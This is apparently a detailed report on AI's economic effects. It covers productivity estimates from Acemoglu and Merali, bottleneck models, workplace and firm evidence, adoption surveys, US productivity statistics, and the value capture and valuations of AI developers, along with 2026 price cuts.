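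The tasks in Merali's experiment, which took about 26 minutes on average, may not be typical of the work to which he applied the results. For tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, he found no statistically significant gain in speed or quality. But his participants used a plain chatbot with few of the tools that AI companies already offered, so his results probably understate what AI agents can do. An estimate between 2% and 9% fits his evidence better than 20% does, and even 2% is more than twice Acemoglu's figure.

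### What the calculations leave out

Acemoglu lists four ways AI can raise productivity: it can take over a task, help a person do it, improve a task that machines already do, or create new tasks. His estimate counts the first two. He leaves out improvements to tasks that machines already do because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and older software took over.

New tasks could be the largest omission. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Acemoglu said that about 40 to 50% of the work people now do in the United States is related to new tasks. An economist in 1940 who had multiplied the cost of existing tasks by the likely savings would have missed all of this work. He includes the reorganisation of production among new tasks, so his estimate also leaves out the kind of change that eventually made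 electricity profitable in factories.

Merali's results hint at how much reorganisation could matter. On tasks that needed no outside tools, the strongest models working alone received average grades above 6 out of 7. People using those same models averaged about 4.3, hardly more than people using weak ones, because they were making good drafts worse. A company that redesigned the job so that nobody rewrote the model's work might gain much more than the experiment suggests. It would also need fewer people to do the job, which would be bad for the work test.

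New tasks can also be harmful. Acemoglu's examples include deepfakes, manipulative advertising and cyberattacks, all of which can add to measured output. He drew on research showing that social media users would pay to keep it while everyone else has it, but would prefer that nobody had it. He used this research in what he called a very speculative calculation, in which AI appears to raise output by 2% but leaves people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of their consumption. Growth figures can therefore overstate the benefit of AI as well as understate it.

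Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out faster science, which is a more serious gap for anyone who expects explosive growth. He left it out because he thought large advances were unlikely within ten years. If AI-assisted research raised productivity growth by even half a percentage point a year, it would add about 5% over a decade, nearly eight times his whole estimate. AI has advanced so far in mathematics and research since he wrote that a forecast today needs a better reason to leave it out.

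More research does not automatically mean more growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that choose between ambitious inventions and small improvements. In the model, AI makes ambitious inventions easier but also helps competitors replace them sooner, so inventors have less time to profit. Past a certain level of automation, companies may retreat to small improvements. Knowledge can still grow faster, because the improvements come more often, but it can also grow more slowly. The paper also cites evidence that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics studied has narrowed by nearly 5%.

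The last omission is progress in AI itself. Acemoglu took his 27% from two trials of early language models, both published in 2023, and applied it to the whole decade. Merali was right to object. His 8% a year is a reasonable first attempt at a correction, though it assumes that a trend from the first three years after ChatGPT's release will last another ten.

### Why the slowest tasks can set the pace

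Many economists who accept that AI will improve quickly still doubt that economic growth will rise quickly, because of bottlenecks. In an economy that makes only houses, for example, each house might take 1,000 hours to design and 1,000 hours to build. AI makes designers 30% more productive every year, while builders improve by 1% a year. Extra designs cannot replace construction work, so every house still needs both design and building.

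| | Hours to design a house | Hours to build it | Share of hours spent on building | Growth in output per hour over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 13.7% |
| After 10 years | 73 | 905 | 93% | 2.7% |
| After 20 years | 5 | 820 | 99% | 1.1% |

Designers are improving just as fast in year 20 as at the start, but by then almost nobody spends time on design, so the improvement hardly matters. Hulten's theorem fails in this case. An economist who kept design at half of all costs would predict that output per hour would rise 3.9 times in the first ten years, when it actually doubles.

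Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a model on this principle in 2026. As Bazzichi and colleagues summarise it, AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but growth remains slow because labour improves slowly and other tasks are poor substitutes for the work people do. Jones makes a similar argument about "weak links" in another paper from 2026. He has also applied the argument to research. If AI speeds up some steps of a project but not others, such as a slow experiment, the slow steps limit how quickly researchers produce new ideas, which would weaken an intelligence explosion as well as ordinary growth.

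Economists measure the strength of a bottleneck by the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. In the house example it is zero. Whenever it is below one, the slow tasks limit output, however cheap everything else becomes. At one or above there is no such limit, because the economy can keep shifting towards what AI does well. For example, a builder might use AI to design houses that need far less labour on site.

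The ceiling on output may still be high. If AI made design free and builders did not improve, output would double. If it made 90% of all work free, output could rise tenfold before the remaining 10% limited further growth. Growth can also be very fast before output reaches the ceiling. In the house economy, output per hour grows by an average of 4.5% a year over the 20 years, well above the historical range, although growth falls to about 1% by the end. The bottleneck argument is therefore stronger evidence that a boom will end than that there won't be one.

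The ceiling also rises at an increasing rate as AI learns more tasks. Going from 50% of work to 51% lifts it from 2 times the original output to 2.04 times, while going from 98% to 99% lifts it from 50 times to 100 times. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses this property to argue that even a steady pace of automation could produce accelerating growth near the end, because the last tasks AI learns are the most valuable, since they remove the last bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues reached a related result in 2026, also summarised by Bazzichi and colleagues. In their model, growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, provided that AI takes over tasks fast enough.

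So the argument holds only while AI cannot do some important work and other work cannot replace it. Robots that could build houses would end the bottleneck in the example. Economists who expect bottlenecks to last are in effect predicting how long these conditions will last, which they cannot work out from a growth model.

As long as a bottleneck task still needs people, the workers who do it are in a strong position. After 20 years in the house economy, 99% of working hours go into building, and the owner of the design software can collect very little of the economy's spending. Bottlenecks can therefore keep power with workers, although they could also benefit the owner of a scarce input such as land or energy.

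### What Acemoglu has said since

Acemoglu hardly changed his forecast in 2026. In April he rejected Amodei's and Altman's predictions of widespread automation within a few years, according to *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026). In May, according to Digital Today, he said that his view had not changed much in two years because studies had not found a clear effect of AI on employment or layoffs. He named AI agents as one of the things to watch. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives his June forecast as a productivity gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated in the near term.

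Acemoglu does not deny that the models have improved. In August he told Lichtenberg (*Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, 2026) that anyone who thinks AI only produces plausible-sounding noise must be ignoring the evidence, and he praised its mathematical proofs. But he said that the models still need "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that he saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. In an October exchange collected by Gans (*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, 2026), he granted that current models have impressive capabilities but suggested that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence".

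He has not updated his numbers to reflect these concessions. In 2024 he estimated that AI could profitably do about 5% of tasks, by combining early ratings of language models with a study of computer vision. If agents could instead profitably do half of the work he thought AI could affect, and halved its labour cost, the gain over ten years would be 0.199 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.535 = 2.7%, compared with his estimate of 0.55%. That is still less than 0.3 percentage points a year. His estimate is probably too low, but his broader conclusion that automating existing tasks will add modestly to growth holds even after a large correction.

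The estimate of modest gains would not hold if AI could do nearly everything. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg in June that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", which he doubted was near. He argued that current models cannot read a room or connect ideas from distant fields. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the proofs he praised two months later. If AGI is closer than he thinks, his reasoning implies much larger gains.

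He also thinks AI could do harm even if the gain is small. According to *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026), he is among the economists who warn that unemployment could triple within a decade if AI continues on its current course. His warning is compatible with a low productivity forecast, because a company can replace a worker with a machine that is only slightly cheaper.

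## What productivity and adoption figures show

Acemoglu and Merali both estimated AI's effect on a whole economy from its effect on single tasks. Researchers can also measure the gain across a whole job, a firm and national output, and it shrinks at almost every step. In experiments, AI commonly makes people 15 to 60% more productive at a task, while US output per hour is growing only slightly faster than its average rate since 1947.

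### Gains on single tasks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), puts the usual productivity gain at 20 to 60% in controlled studies and 15 to 30% in most workplace experiments. Researchers choose the tasks in controlled studies, and these tend to be short and self-contained. In the best-known coding experiment, 95 developers built a simple web server, and those who had the AI assistant GitHub Copilot finished about 55% faster. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that GitHub's own researchers measured this gain. Three field experiments later gave 4,867 developers an assistant for their ordinary work. According to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), they completed 26% more tasks, about half the gain in the laboratory. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that one widely cited study of customer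 support found an average gain of 14 to 15%.

AI can also slow people down. In early 2025 the research organisation METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on software they knew well. AI made them 19% slower, although they had expected it to make them 20 to 24% faster. This is a reason for some caution about surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 but could not get a reliable result. METR (2026) explained that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from it, so the trial would have understated the gain. Birchtree's blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, though METR had only very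 weak evidence of how much.

### A trial at Alibaba

In a trial of an AI agent in customer service, a large gain on some tasks became a small gain on the whole job. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 workers who answered customers' messages on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, in August 2024. Everyone worked without the agent for the first two weeks. For the next 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers had the agent and the other 345 did not.

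The agent handled only chats about standard problems, which Alibaba called "AI-eligible". It talked to the customer directly while a worker supervised. The worker could take over at any time, and a monitoring program alerted the worker when the agent was stuck or the customer was getting annoyed. Workers still answered all other chats themselves.

| Chats | Change in average length | Change in customer rating (out of 5) |
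|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| All AI-eligible chats | −16.8% | −0.41 |
| Chats not eligible for AI | −1.8% | +0.09 |
| All chats | −3.2% | No significant change |

The gain fell from 64.6% to 16.8% because the agent finished only 35% of its chats alone. When a worker had to take over a chat, it took longer than if a person had handled it from the start. The increase was 19.1% if the agent had met a problem it could not solve and 40.8% if the monitoring program had detected a frustrated customer. The gain then fell to 3.2% because only 5.8% of all chats were eligible.

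More than half of that 3.2% probably came from chats the agent did not handle. The eligible chats contributed roughly 0.058 × 16.8 = 1.0 percentage point, and the others contributed about 0.942 × 1.8 = 1.7 points. Workers with the agent switched between conversations less often, so they could give more attention to the difficult ones.

Chat length is an imperfect measure of labour, because a worker spends very little time on a chat that the agent finishes alone. But the agent finished only about 2% of all chats alone (0.35 × 0.058), so it still saved little labour, mainly because Alibaba gave it so few chats. Models have improved greatly since August 2024, and a company that could trust an agent with half its chats would save far more.

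### Coding agents and better models

Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, already do a much larger share of a job. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft engineers who started using two such agents in January 2026. They counted merged pull requests, which are finished changes added to a shared body of code, and estimated how many the adopters would have merged without the agents, based on colleagues who didn't use them. The adopters merged 24% more than that estimate (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 33.7%). The gain had not clearly faded after almost four months, and it was in addition to any gain from the AI assistants the engineers already had.

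This is good evidence that agents increase the amount of code, but weaker evidence that they increase its value, because a pull request can fix a serious fault or a spelling mistake. The engineers also chose whether to use the agents, and all three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of one of the agents.

A stronger model does not necessarily add much for people who already have a good one. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 developers who had used it and had to switch to weaker models. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But there was little room for improvement, because these developers had been merging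 more than 90% of their pull requests, usually without anyone else's approval.

Hua also studied ordinary model upgrades, counting how much work developers merged each week. Those who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more than those who did not, with a confidence interval of −4.9% to +10.2%. That interval includes the 8% annual improvement on which Merali based his forecast, so the study does not refute the forecast. But it shows that a rise of 5 to 18 points on a coding benchmark need not produce a visible jump in merged work.

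### What workers do with the time they save

Saved time raises output only if people use it to produce something. Rivaton's *Who will solve the AI productivity puzzle?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave 7,137 office workers at 66 large companies an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. After six months, the workers were spending less time on email but were not completing more tasks. They used most of the saved hours to work fewer evenings at home. That is a real benefit, but it would count as higher output per hour only if official statistics had recorded those evenings as working time.

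The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including software developers, teachers and accountants. They linked the answers to official records and found no measurable difference in how pay and hours had changed since ChatGPT's release between people who used chatbots and similar people who did not. The data rule out an average effect larger than 2%, and the result was the same for daily users and for people who reported large gains.

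Workplaces had still changed. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 28% of workers used them daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. About 85% of users spent the time they saved on other work, while fewer than 10% used it for more breaks or leisure.

These answers suggest that employers were getting more work for the same pay. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check this because their financial records for firms stopped in 2022. Their study shows that the gain had not reached workers' earnings by December 2024, but not whether firms were producing more. It also ended before coding agents became common.

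### What firms report

Surveys of firms find few large effects either. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Many of the firms had adopted generative AI, but few saw much effect on employment or productivity. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Profit is only a rough guide to productivity, since competition can force a company to pass its savings on to customers. But a company whose staff had become 25% more productive would probably notice some effect on profit, at least for a while.

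One reason for the difference between workers and firms is that a firm's output depends on more than its fastest workers. The bottleneck argument also applies within a single company. If developers write code faster but the people who test and release it do not speed up, unfinished work piles up. *Vibe Coding* cites the 2024 DORA report, an industry survey of tens of thousands of developers. Most expected AI to make individuals more productive, even though their organisations were delivering software more slowly and less reliably.

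Early productivity figures may also overstate later gains because the first users of a technology are often the people it helps most. In *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, Agyekum (2026) warns that forecasts based on early adopters will be too high if later adopters gain less or if each extra hour of use brings a smaller benefit. He has so far tested his method only on synthetic data, so he has not shown that either is happening.

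### How many firms and workers use AI

Estimates of adoption depend heavily on who is surveyed. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses, and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20% of them were using AI from December 2025 to May 2026. By December 2026 the figure was a quarter, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share is higher when firms are weighted by number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), another Census Bureau study, found that 18% of firms used AI and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

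Surveys of individuals give even higher figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of people were using generative AI for work in November 2025. Some workers use it without help from their employer. In Denmark, 41% of workers whose employers had done nothing to introduce chatbots had tried one at work.

Part of the apparent rise in US adoption comes from a change in survey wording. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve 2026). A firm that used AI only for its accounts might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Canada's figures still refer to producing goods and services, and they show rapid growth, from 6.1% of businesses using AI in the second quarter of 2024 to 19.2% two years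 later (Agyekum).

Firms have become fairly good at predicting their own AI adoption. In late 2025, just over 20% of US businesses expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did, according to a government working paper reported by the news site TechInformed. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not reliably match what later happened in their industries.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI could have added to productivity by now. Suppose AI helps with a quarter of a user's work and cuts the time that work takes by 20%. The user then saves 5% of their working hours. If 41% of workers save that much, the total saving is 0.41 × 5%, or about 2.1% of all working hours, which would have added about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the three years after ChatGPT's release.

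But many of those people use AI only occasionally. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 16% of US employees said they used it daily. If only these daily users save time, and they save 5% of their hours, the total saving is 0.8% of all employees' hours, or about 0.2 percentage points a year over nearly four years. Both estimates assume that people turn all the saved time into output, which the office-assistant experiment makes doubtful.

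### The US productivity figures

A contribution of 0.2 to 0.7 points a year would be hard to see in national statistics. The latest official figures come from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and they cover businesses other than farms:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Since early 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
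| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

Productivity has grown much faster since late 2019 than in the previous business cycle, when it grew 1.5% a year. Output per hour is now about 5% higher than it would have been at that rate. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT was released, so AI cannot be the whole explanation, and the current rate is only roughly the long-run average. These figures are still consistent with AI being an ordinary productivity tool.

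The 4.9% is the highest quarterly figure since 2020, but it is an annualised rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Output per hour rose by about 1.2% in the quarter itself. Growth in the previous quarter was 2.1% at an annual rate. Growth for the whole year was 2.4%, so the two quarters before that must have averaged only about 1.3%.

Quarterly figures also change as better data arrive. The Bureau's earlier notice, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, put productivity growth at 3.6% for the third quarter and 2.1% for the year. The 1.3-percentage-point revision to the quarterly figure was larger than the annual contribution that AI might plausibly have made.

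Output per hour can also jump because companies sell more before they hire more. In the third quarter, output rose at a rate of 4.9% while hours worked did not change. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) connects the productivity surge with weak hiring, which averaged 63,000 jobs a month. Employers may have needed fewer people because of AI, or they may have asked existing staff to handle a temporary rush, in which case productivity should fall back when they hire.

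Output per hour at nonfinancial corporations rose by 5.0% over the year, and this figure in the release does look like the start of a boom. These companies make up a large part of the business sector, so either productivity growth was very weak in the rest of the sector or the corporate and business-sector measures disagree. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1%. A few more quarters of growth near 5% at nonfinancial corporations would be much stronger evidence of a boom.

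### Why AI raises GDP before anyone uses it

Building a datacentre adds to GDP whether or not anyone ever uses it. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a datacentre, including $6 billion on imported chips. GDP rises by $4 billion, because imports do not count towards domestic output.

Spending of this kind is already large enough to affect US growth. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. Chip imports offset part of this. The government later raised its estimate of overall growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the revision to AI construction, software investment and consumer spending.

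Investment adds to GDP growth only while it is rising. If companies spend $400 billion on domestic construction and equipment one year and $500 billion the next, the increase adds $100 billion to GDP. If they spend $500 billion again in the third year, investment adds nothing to growth, even though they are still building at a record pace. Strong GDP growth can therefore mean that companies expect AI to be useful, but it does not show that AI has made anyone else more productive.

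### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity might also understate what AI will eventually do. In *The productivity J-curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that a general-purpose technology requires investment that statisticians mostly do not count. Companies have to train staff, redesign jobs and work out new procedures, much as factory owners had to reorganise production around electric motors. Wages for this work count as costs, but the resulting improvements in organisation do not count as output. Productivity therefore looks too low while companies are reorganising and too high when the results arrive. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

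Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For a year, five of them stop their normal work to reorganise the company around AI. Afterwards the five return to their normal work, and each of the 100 workers produces 10% more.

| | Measured output | Measured growth | Growth if reorganisation counts as output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | – | – |
| During the reorganisation | 95 | −5% | 0% |
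| Afterwards | 110 | +15.8% | +10% |

Someone who looked only at the middle year would conclude that AI had made the company less productive, while someone who looked only at the last year would overestimate the gain by 50%. The true gain was 10%, and part of it came from a year of unrecorded work by five people.

Humlum and Vestergaard think some Danish workplaces may be at the bottom of such a curve. About 26% of the new AI-related work in their survey consisted of fitting AI into the workplace, the kind of investment the theory describes. Another 35% consisted of checking AI's output and making sure that people used it properly. Unless AI becomes reliable enough to need less checking, that work may take up staff time indefinitely, with no later boom to make up for it.

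The J-curve is a weaker explanation for the United States as a whole. Measured productivity there has not dipped, so other improvements would have to be offsetting any dip. Uncounted investment reduces measured growth only while it is increasing. Like the uncounted benefits of free chatbots, it would have to grow by another $300 billion every year to hide one percentage point of US growth. A smaller effect is quite possible. Even if there is a dip, we could not infer from it how large the later gains will be.

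### How to tell a delayed boom from a small gain

A technology that will pay off later and one that will never pay off much can produce the same disappointing figures for years. More detailed data could separate them:

| Data | If a boom is on the way | If the gain is small |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour at early adopters, by years since adoption | Keeps rising after the first few years | Rises once, then levels off |
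| Results at firms that adopt later | About as good as at early adopters, or better | Worse than at early adopters |
| Staff time spent on training and reorganisation | Falls while output keeps rising | Stays high, or falls because firms give up |
| Total factor productivity | Speeds up | Stays near its old rate, even if investment in datacentres raises output per hour |

Comparing firms by years since adoption would be the most useful, because it does not depend on what else is happening in the economy in a given year. It requires records that link each firm's use of AI to its output. Agyekum designed his method for Canadian records of this kind but has not yet applied it to them. The Danish researchers could follow the workplaces in their study for longer once they have financial records for the years after 2022.

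National figures can show whether AI has raised productivity growth only if the gain is large. Suppose that unrelated events push annual growth about one percentage point above or below its trend in a typical year, and that these errors are independent. A four-year average would then typically be wrong by half a point, and a 16-year average by a quarter of a point. Economists can be reasonably confident that growth has changed if the change is at least twice the typical error. On these assumptions, an increase of two points a year would show up in about one year, an increase of one point in four years, and an increase of half a point only after 16. If AI had already started the explosive growth that some of its developers forecast, it would be obvious in the US figures, but a gain of the size Acemoglu expects could remain undetectable throughout his ten-year forecast.

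## Who keeps the gain: AI sellers, business users or customers

A technology can make a society much richer without making its inventors rich. Value capture is the share of a technology's total benefit that its seller keeps as profit. Whether the gain from AI is small or large, this share determines how much of it goes to the companies that develop AI.

Suppose an accounting firm uses AI to prepare a tax return and saves $100 of staff time. It pays the AI company $10, and the AI company spends $4 on computing. The total benefit is $96, of which the AI company keeps $6, or about 6%. The accounting firm keeps the other $90 for as long as its rivals lack similar AI. Once the rivals have it, all the firms can cut their fees to compete, and most of the $90 goes to their clients.

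### What innovators usually keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations, based on data on US non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2001. By his estimate, innovators initially kept about 7% of the benefit, then lost about a fifth of their advantage to competition each year. At that rate, an innovator keeps 7% × 0.8⁵ ≈ 2.3% after five years and less than 1% after ten.

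The 2.2% share is an average over the whole economy, and a company with a strong patent or a dominant product can keep far more. If AI added $10 trillion a year to output, 2.2% of that would be $220 billion. Acemoglu's estimate implies a gain of $200 billion a year for the United States, and 2.2% of that would be $4.4 billion.

### Scarce complements

Much of the rest can go to companies that own something the innovator needs. The economist Teece calls these complementary assets in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*. A new medical device, for example, needs a factory to make it, a sales force that hospitals trust and engineers to repair it. If rivals can easily copy the device, the profit goes to whoever has these assets.

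His main example is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI invented and introduced to the United States in 1973. The scanner was more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and support that EMI could not provide. General Electric and Technicare could provide both, and they could copy the scanner's essential features. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. The collapse of its scanner business forced EMI to sell itself in 1979.

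The outcome is different if patents or secrecy make an invention hard to copy, because the innovator then has time to build or buy the complementary assets it lacks. Teece thinks such protection is rare. He also argues that once an industry settles on a standard design, competition moves from design to price and complementary assets matter most.

AI models fall in between. A developer can keep a model's parameters secret, but it cannot stop rivals from training a model that does much the same work, and open-weight models follow some months behind. Customers also need software that connects the model to their files and a supplier they trust with their data. In October 2026 Google launched an agent for office work that chooses between its own Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude for each job. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that whoever makes this choice owns the relationship with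 the customer. If he is right, Anthropic could have the better model and still depend on Google for the sale.

### What a small lead is worth

A simple example shows why the price of AI can be so far below its value. Two developers, A and B, each sell a model that reviews contracts. A review is worth $100 to a customer, because a lawyer would charge that much, and costs either developer $2 in computing.

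If sellers A and B offer interchangeable models, customers buy the cheaper one. When A charges $50, B can take all of A's customers by charging $49. A then drops to $48, and they keep undercutting each other until both charge about $2, which is close to cost. This is commoditisation, the process by which rival products become interchangeable and their price falls towards cost.

Now suppose A's model makes slightly fewer mistakes, which saves the customer $1 in corrections. B still cannot charge less than $2, so A can charge just under $3 and win every customer. If B's model cannot review contracts at all, A competes only with the lawyer and can charge almost $100.

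| | Highest price A can charge | A's profit per review | What the customer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models are interchangeable | $2 | $0 | $98 |
| A is better by $1 | $3 | $1 | $98 |
| Only A can do the work | $100 | $98 | $0 |

The leader's price therefore depends on how much better its model is than the next best option, and hardly at all on how useful AI is. In the middle case, A creates $99 of benefit per review and keeps about 1% of it. A billion reviews at $1 each would still earn A $1 billion.

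The example assumes that customers can switch freely and that each developer has enough computing power to serve everyone. If computing power is short, B cannot take on all of A's customers, and both can charge more than $2.

It also leaves out the cost of training the models. At a price of $2, neither developer earns back what it spent on training, so one of them will eventually stop making new models unless it has another source of income. Meta, which has other income, published the parameters of a large model, Muse Spark Open, in October. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from it. Such free releases can hold prices down for years, but only while their makers are willing to pay for them.

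### What the valuations require

Investors have paid prices for OpenAI and Anthropic that make sense only if the companies eventually keep a great deal of money. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) started from those prices and calculated the revenue the companies would need ten years later to justify them. This reverses an ordinary valuation, which forecasts a company's revenue to estimate what the company is worth.

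λ*P* = sum over years 1 to 10 of [*R*ₜ × *m*ₜ ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*] + *q* × *R*₁₀ × *m*₁₀ × (1 + *g*) ÷ [(*r* − *g*) × (1 + *r*)^10]

| Term | Meaning | Value in the main case |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | Price that investors put on the company | $852 billion for OpenAI, $965 billion for Anthropic |
| λ | Part of that price that the business has to justify | 1 (all of it) |
| *R*ₜ | Revenue in year *t*, which grows at a constant rate | Starts at $24 billion for OpenAI, $47 billion for Anthropic |
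| *R*₁₀ | Revenue in year ten | The unknown |
| *m*ₜ | Cash margin, the share of revenue left after all costs, taxes and investment | Rises steadily from −10% to 25% |
| *r* | Discount rate, the yearly return that investors demand | 15% |
| *g* | Yearly growth after year ten | 2% |
| *q* | Weight given to cash after year ten | 1 (full weight) |

The sum covers the cash from the first ten years. Cash counts for less the later it arrives, because at a discount rate of 15% an investor would pay only $100 today for $115 next year. The last term is the value of all the cash after year ten.

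In the main case, OpenAI needs revenue of $1.321 trillion in year ten. A quarter of that, $330 billion, is cash, and this grows 2% to $337 billion the next year. Dividing $337 billion by 0.13, the 15% discount rate minus the 2% growth rate, gives $2.59 trillion, the value in year ten of all later cash. Discounted over ten years, that is $640 billion. Three quarters of OpenAI's $852 billion price therefore depends on what happens after year ten.

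Anthropic needs $1.469 trillion, which brings the total for the two companies to $2.79 trillion. Under more favorable assumptions, the total is $733 billion. Peterson compared these totals with a hypothetical market in which customers worldwide spend $5 trillion a year on AI software and services by 2036.

| Assumptions | Revenue the two companies need in year ten | Share of a $5 trillion market |
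|---|---|---|
| Main case: 15% discount rate, 25% margin | $2.79 trillion | 55.8% |
| 40% margin | $1.68 trillion | 33.5% |
| 10% discount rate | $1.21 trillion | 24.2% |
| 10% discount rate and 40% margin | $733 billion | 14.7% |
| Main case, with half weight on cash after year ten | $4.56 trillion | 91.1% |

In the main case, OpenAI's revenue has to grow by 49% a year for ten years and Anthropic's by 41%. Under more favorable assumptions, these rates fall to 31% and 23%. Subscriptions would supply little of the money. If OpenAI had 200 million paying consumers and 100 million business seats, it would earn about $53 billion a year from subscriptions. In February 2026 it had just over 50 million paying consumers and 9 million business seats. Almost all the rest would have to come from customers who pay per use.

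The $5 trillion market is an assumption, not a forecast by Peterson. The research firm Gartner expects customers to spend about $1 trillion on AI software and services in 2026, though it defines the market differently. The main case would be impossible in a $2 trillion market, because the two companies would need 139.5% of it.

Whether these revenues are plausible depends on how large the gain from AI is. The world pays about $50 trillion a year for labour, and if AI replaced much of it, revenues of $2.79 trillion would be a small part of the saving. But if AI brought the whole world only the 0.66% gain that Acemoglu first estimated, the saving would be about $730 billion a year at today's output. Even under the more favourable assumptions, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to collect practically all of that, leaving almost nothing for their customers. Investors who paid these prices were therefore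 betting on a larger gain than Acemoglu's, on income from something other than selling access to models, or on both.

Only the prices and starting revenues in this calculation are real figures, and the price of a funding round can overstate a company's value because new investors often receive protections that other shareholders lack. The two companies also count revenue differently, but doubling the starting revenues lowers the answer by only 2 to 3%. Early losses matter more. If OpenAI loses $278 billion over the first five years, as the Financial Times reported it expected to, it needs $1.63 trillion in year ten instead of $1.32 trillion.

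Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. By early December the shares were trading 45% higher, which puts the company at about $2.2 trillion. Under Peterson's formula, a valuation of $2 trillion requires Anthropic alone to reach $3.1 trillion in revenue, or $820 billion under the more favorable assumptions.

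### The price war of 2026

AI developers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and their prices fell fast in 2026. On July 30 OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens read and from $6 to $1.20 per million written. Woolf (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that Luna at its old price would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

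More cuts followed in September. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna cost its top business customers half as much as the versions they replaced. On the same day, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. Elon Musk's xAI had released a model the day before and promoted it as good value for money, but these two launches removed much of its price advantage.

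A price cut raises a seller's revenue only if usage grows enough to outweigh it. After a 41% cut, usage has to rise by 69% to keep revenue level. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, reports that prices had fallen 41% since July and usage had risen 50%, so these customers were spending about 11% less. Mills, however, cites a Citadel Securities report that found total spending on AI was still rising. The two sets of figures may cover different customers. Peterson gives figures from Vercel, which passes its clients' requests on to many developers' models. Between June and July the number of tokens OpenAI processed through Vercel nearly doubled, but their value at list prices rose only about 15%. In all three cases customers were getting much more AI for each dollar.

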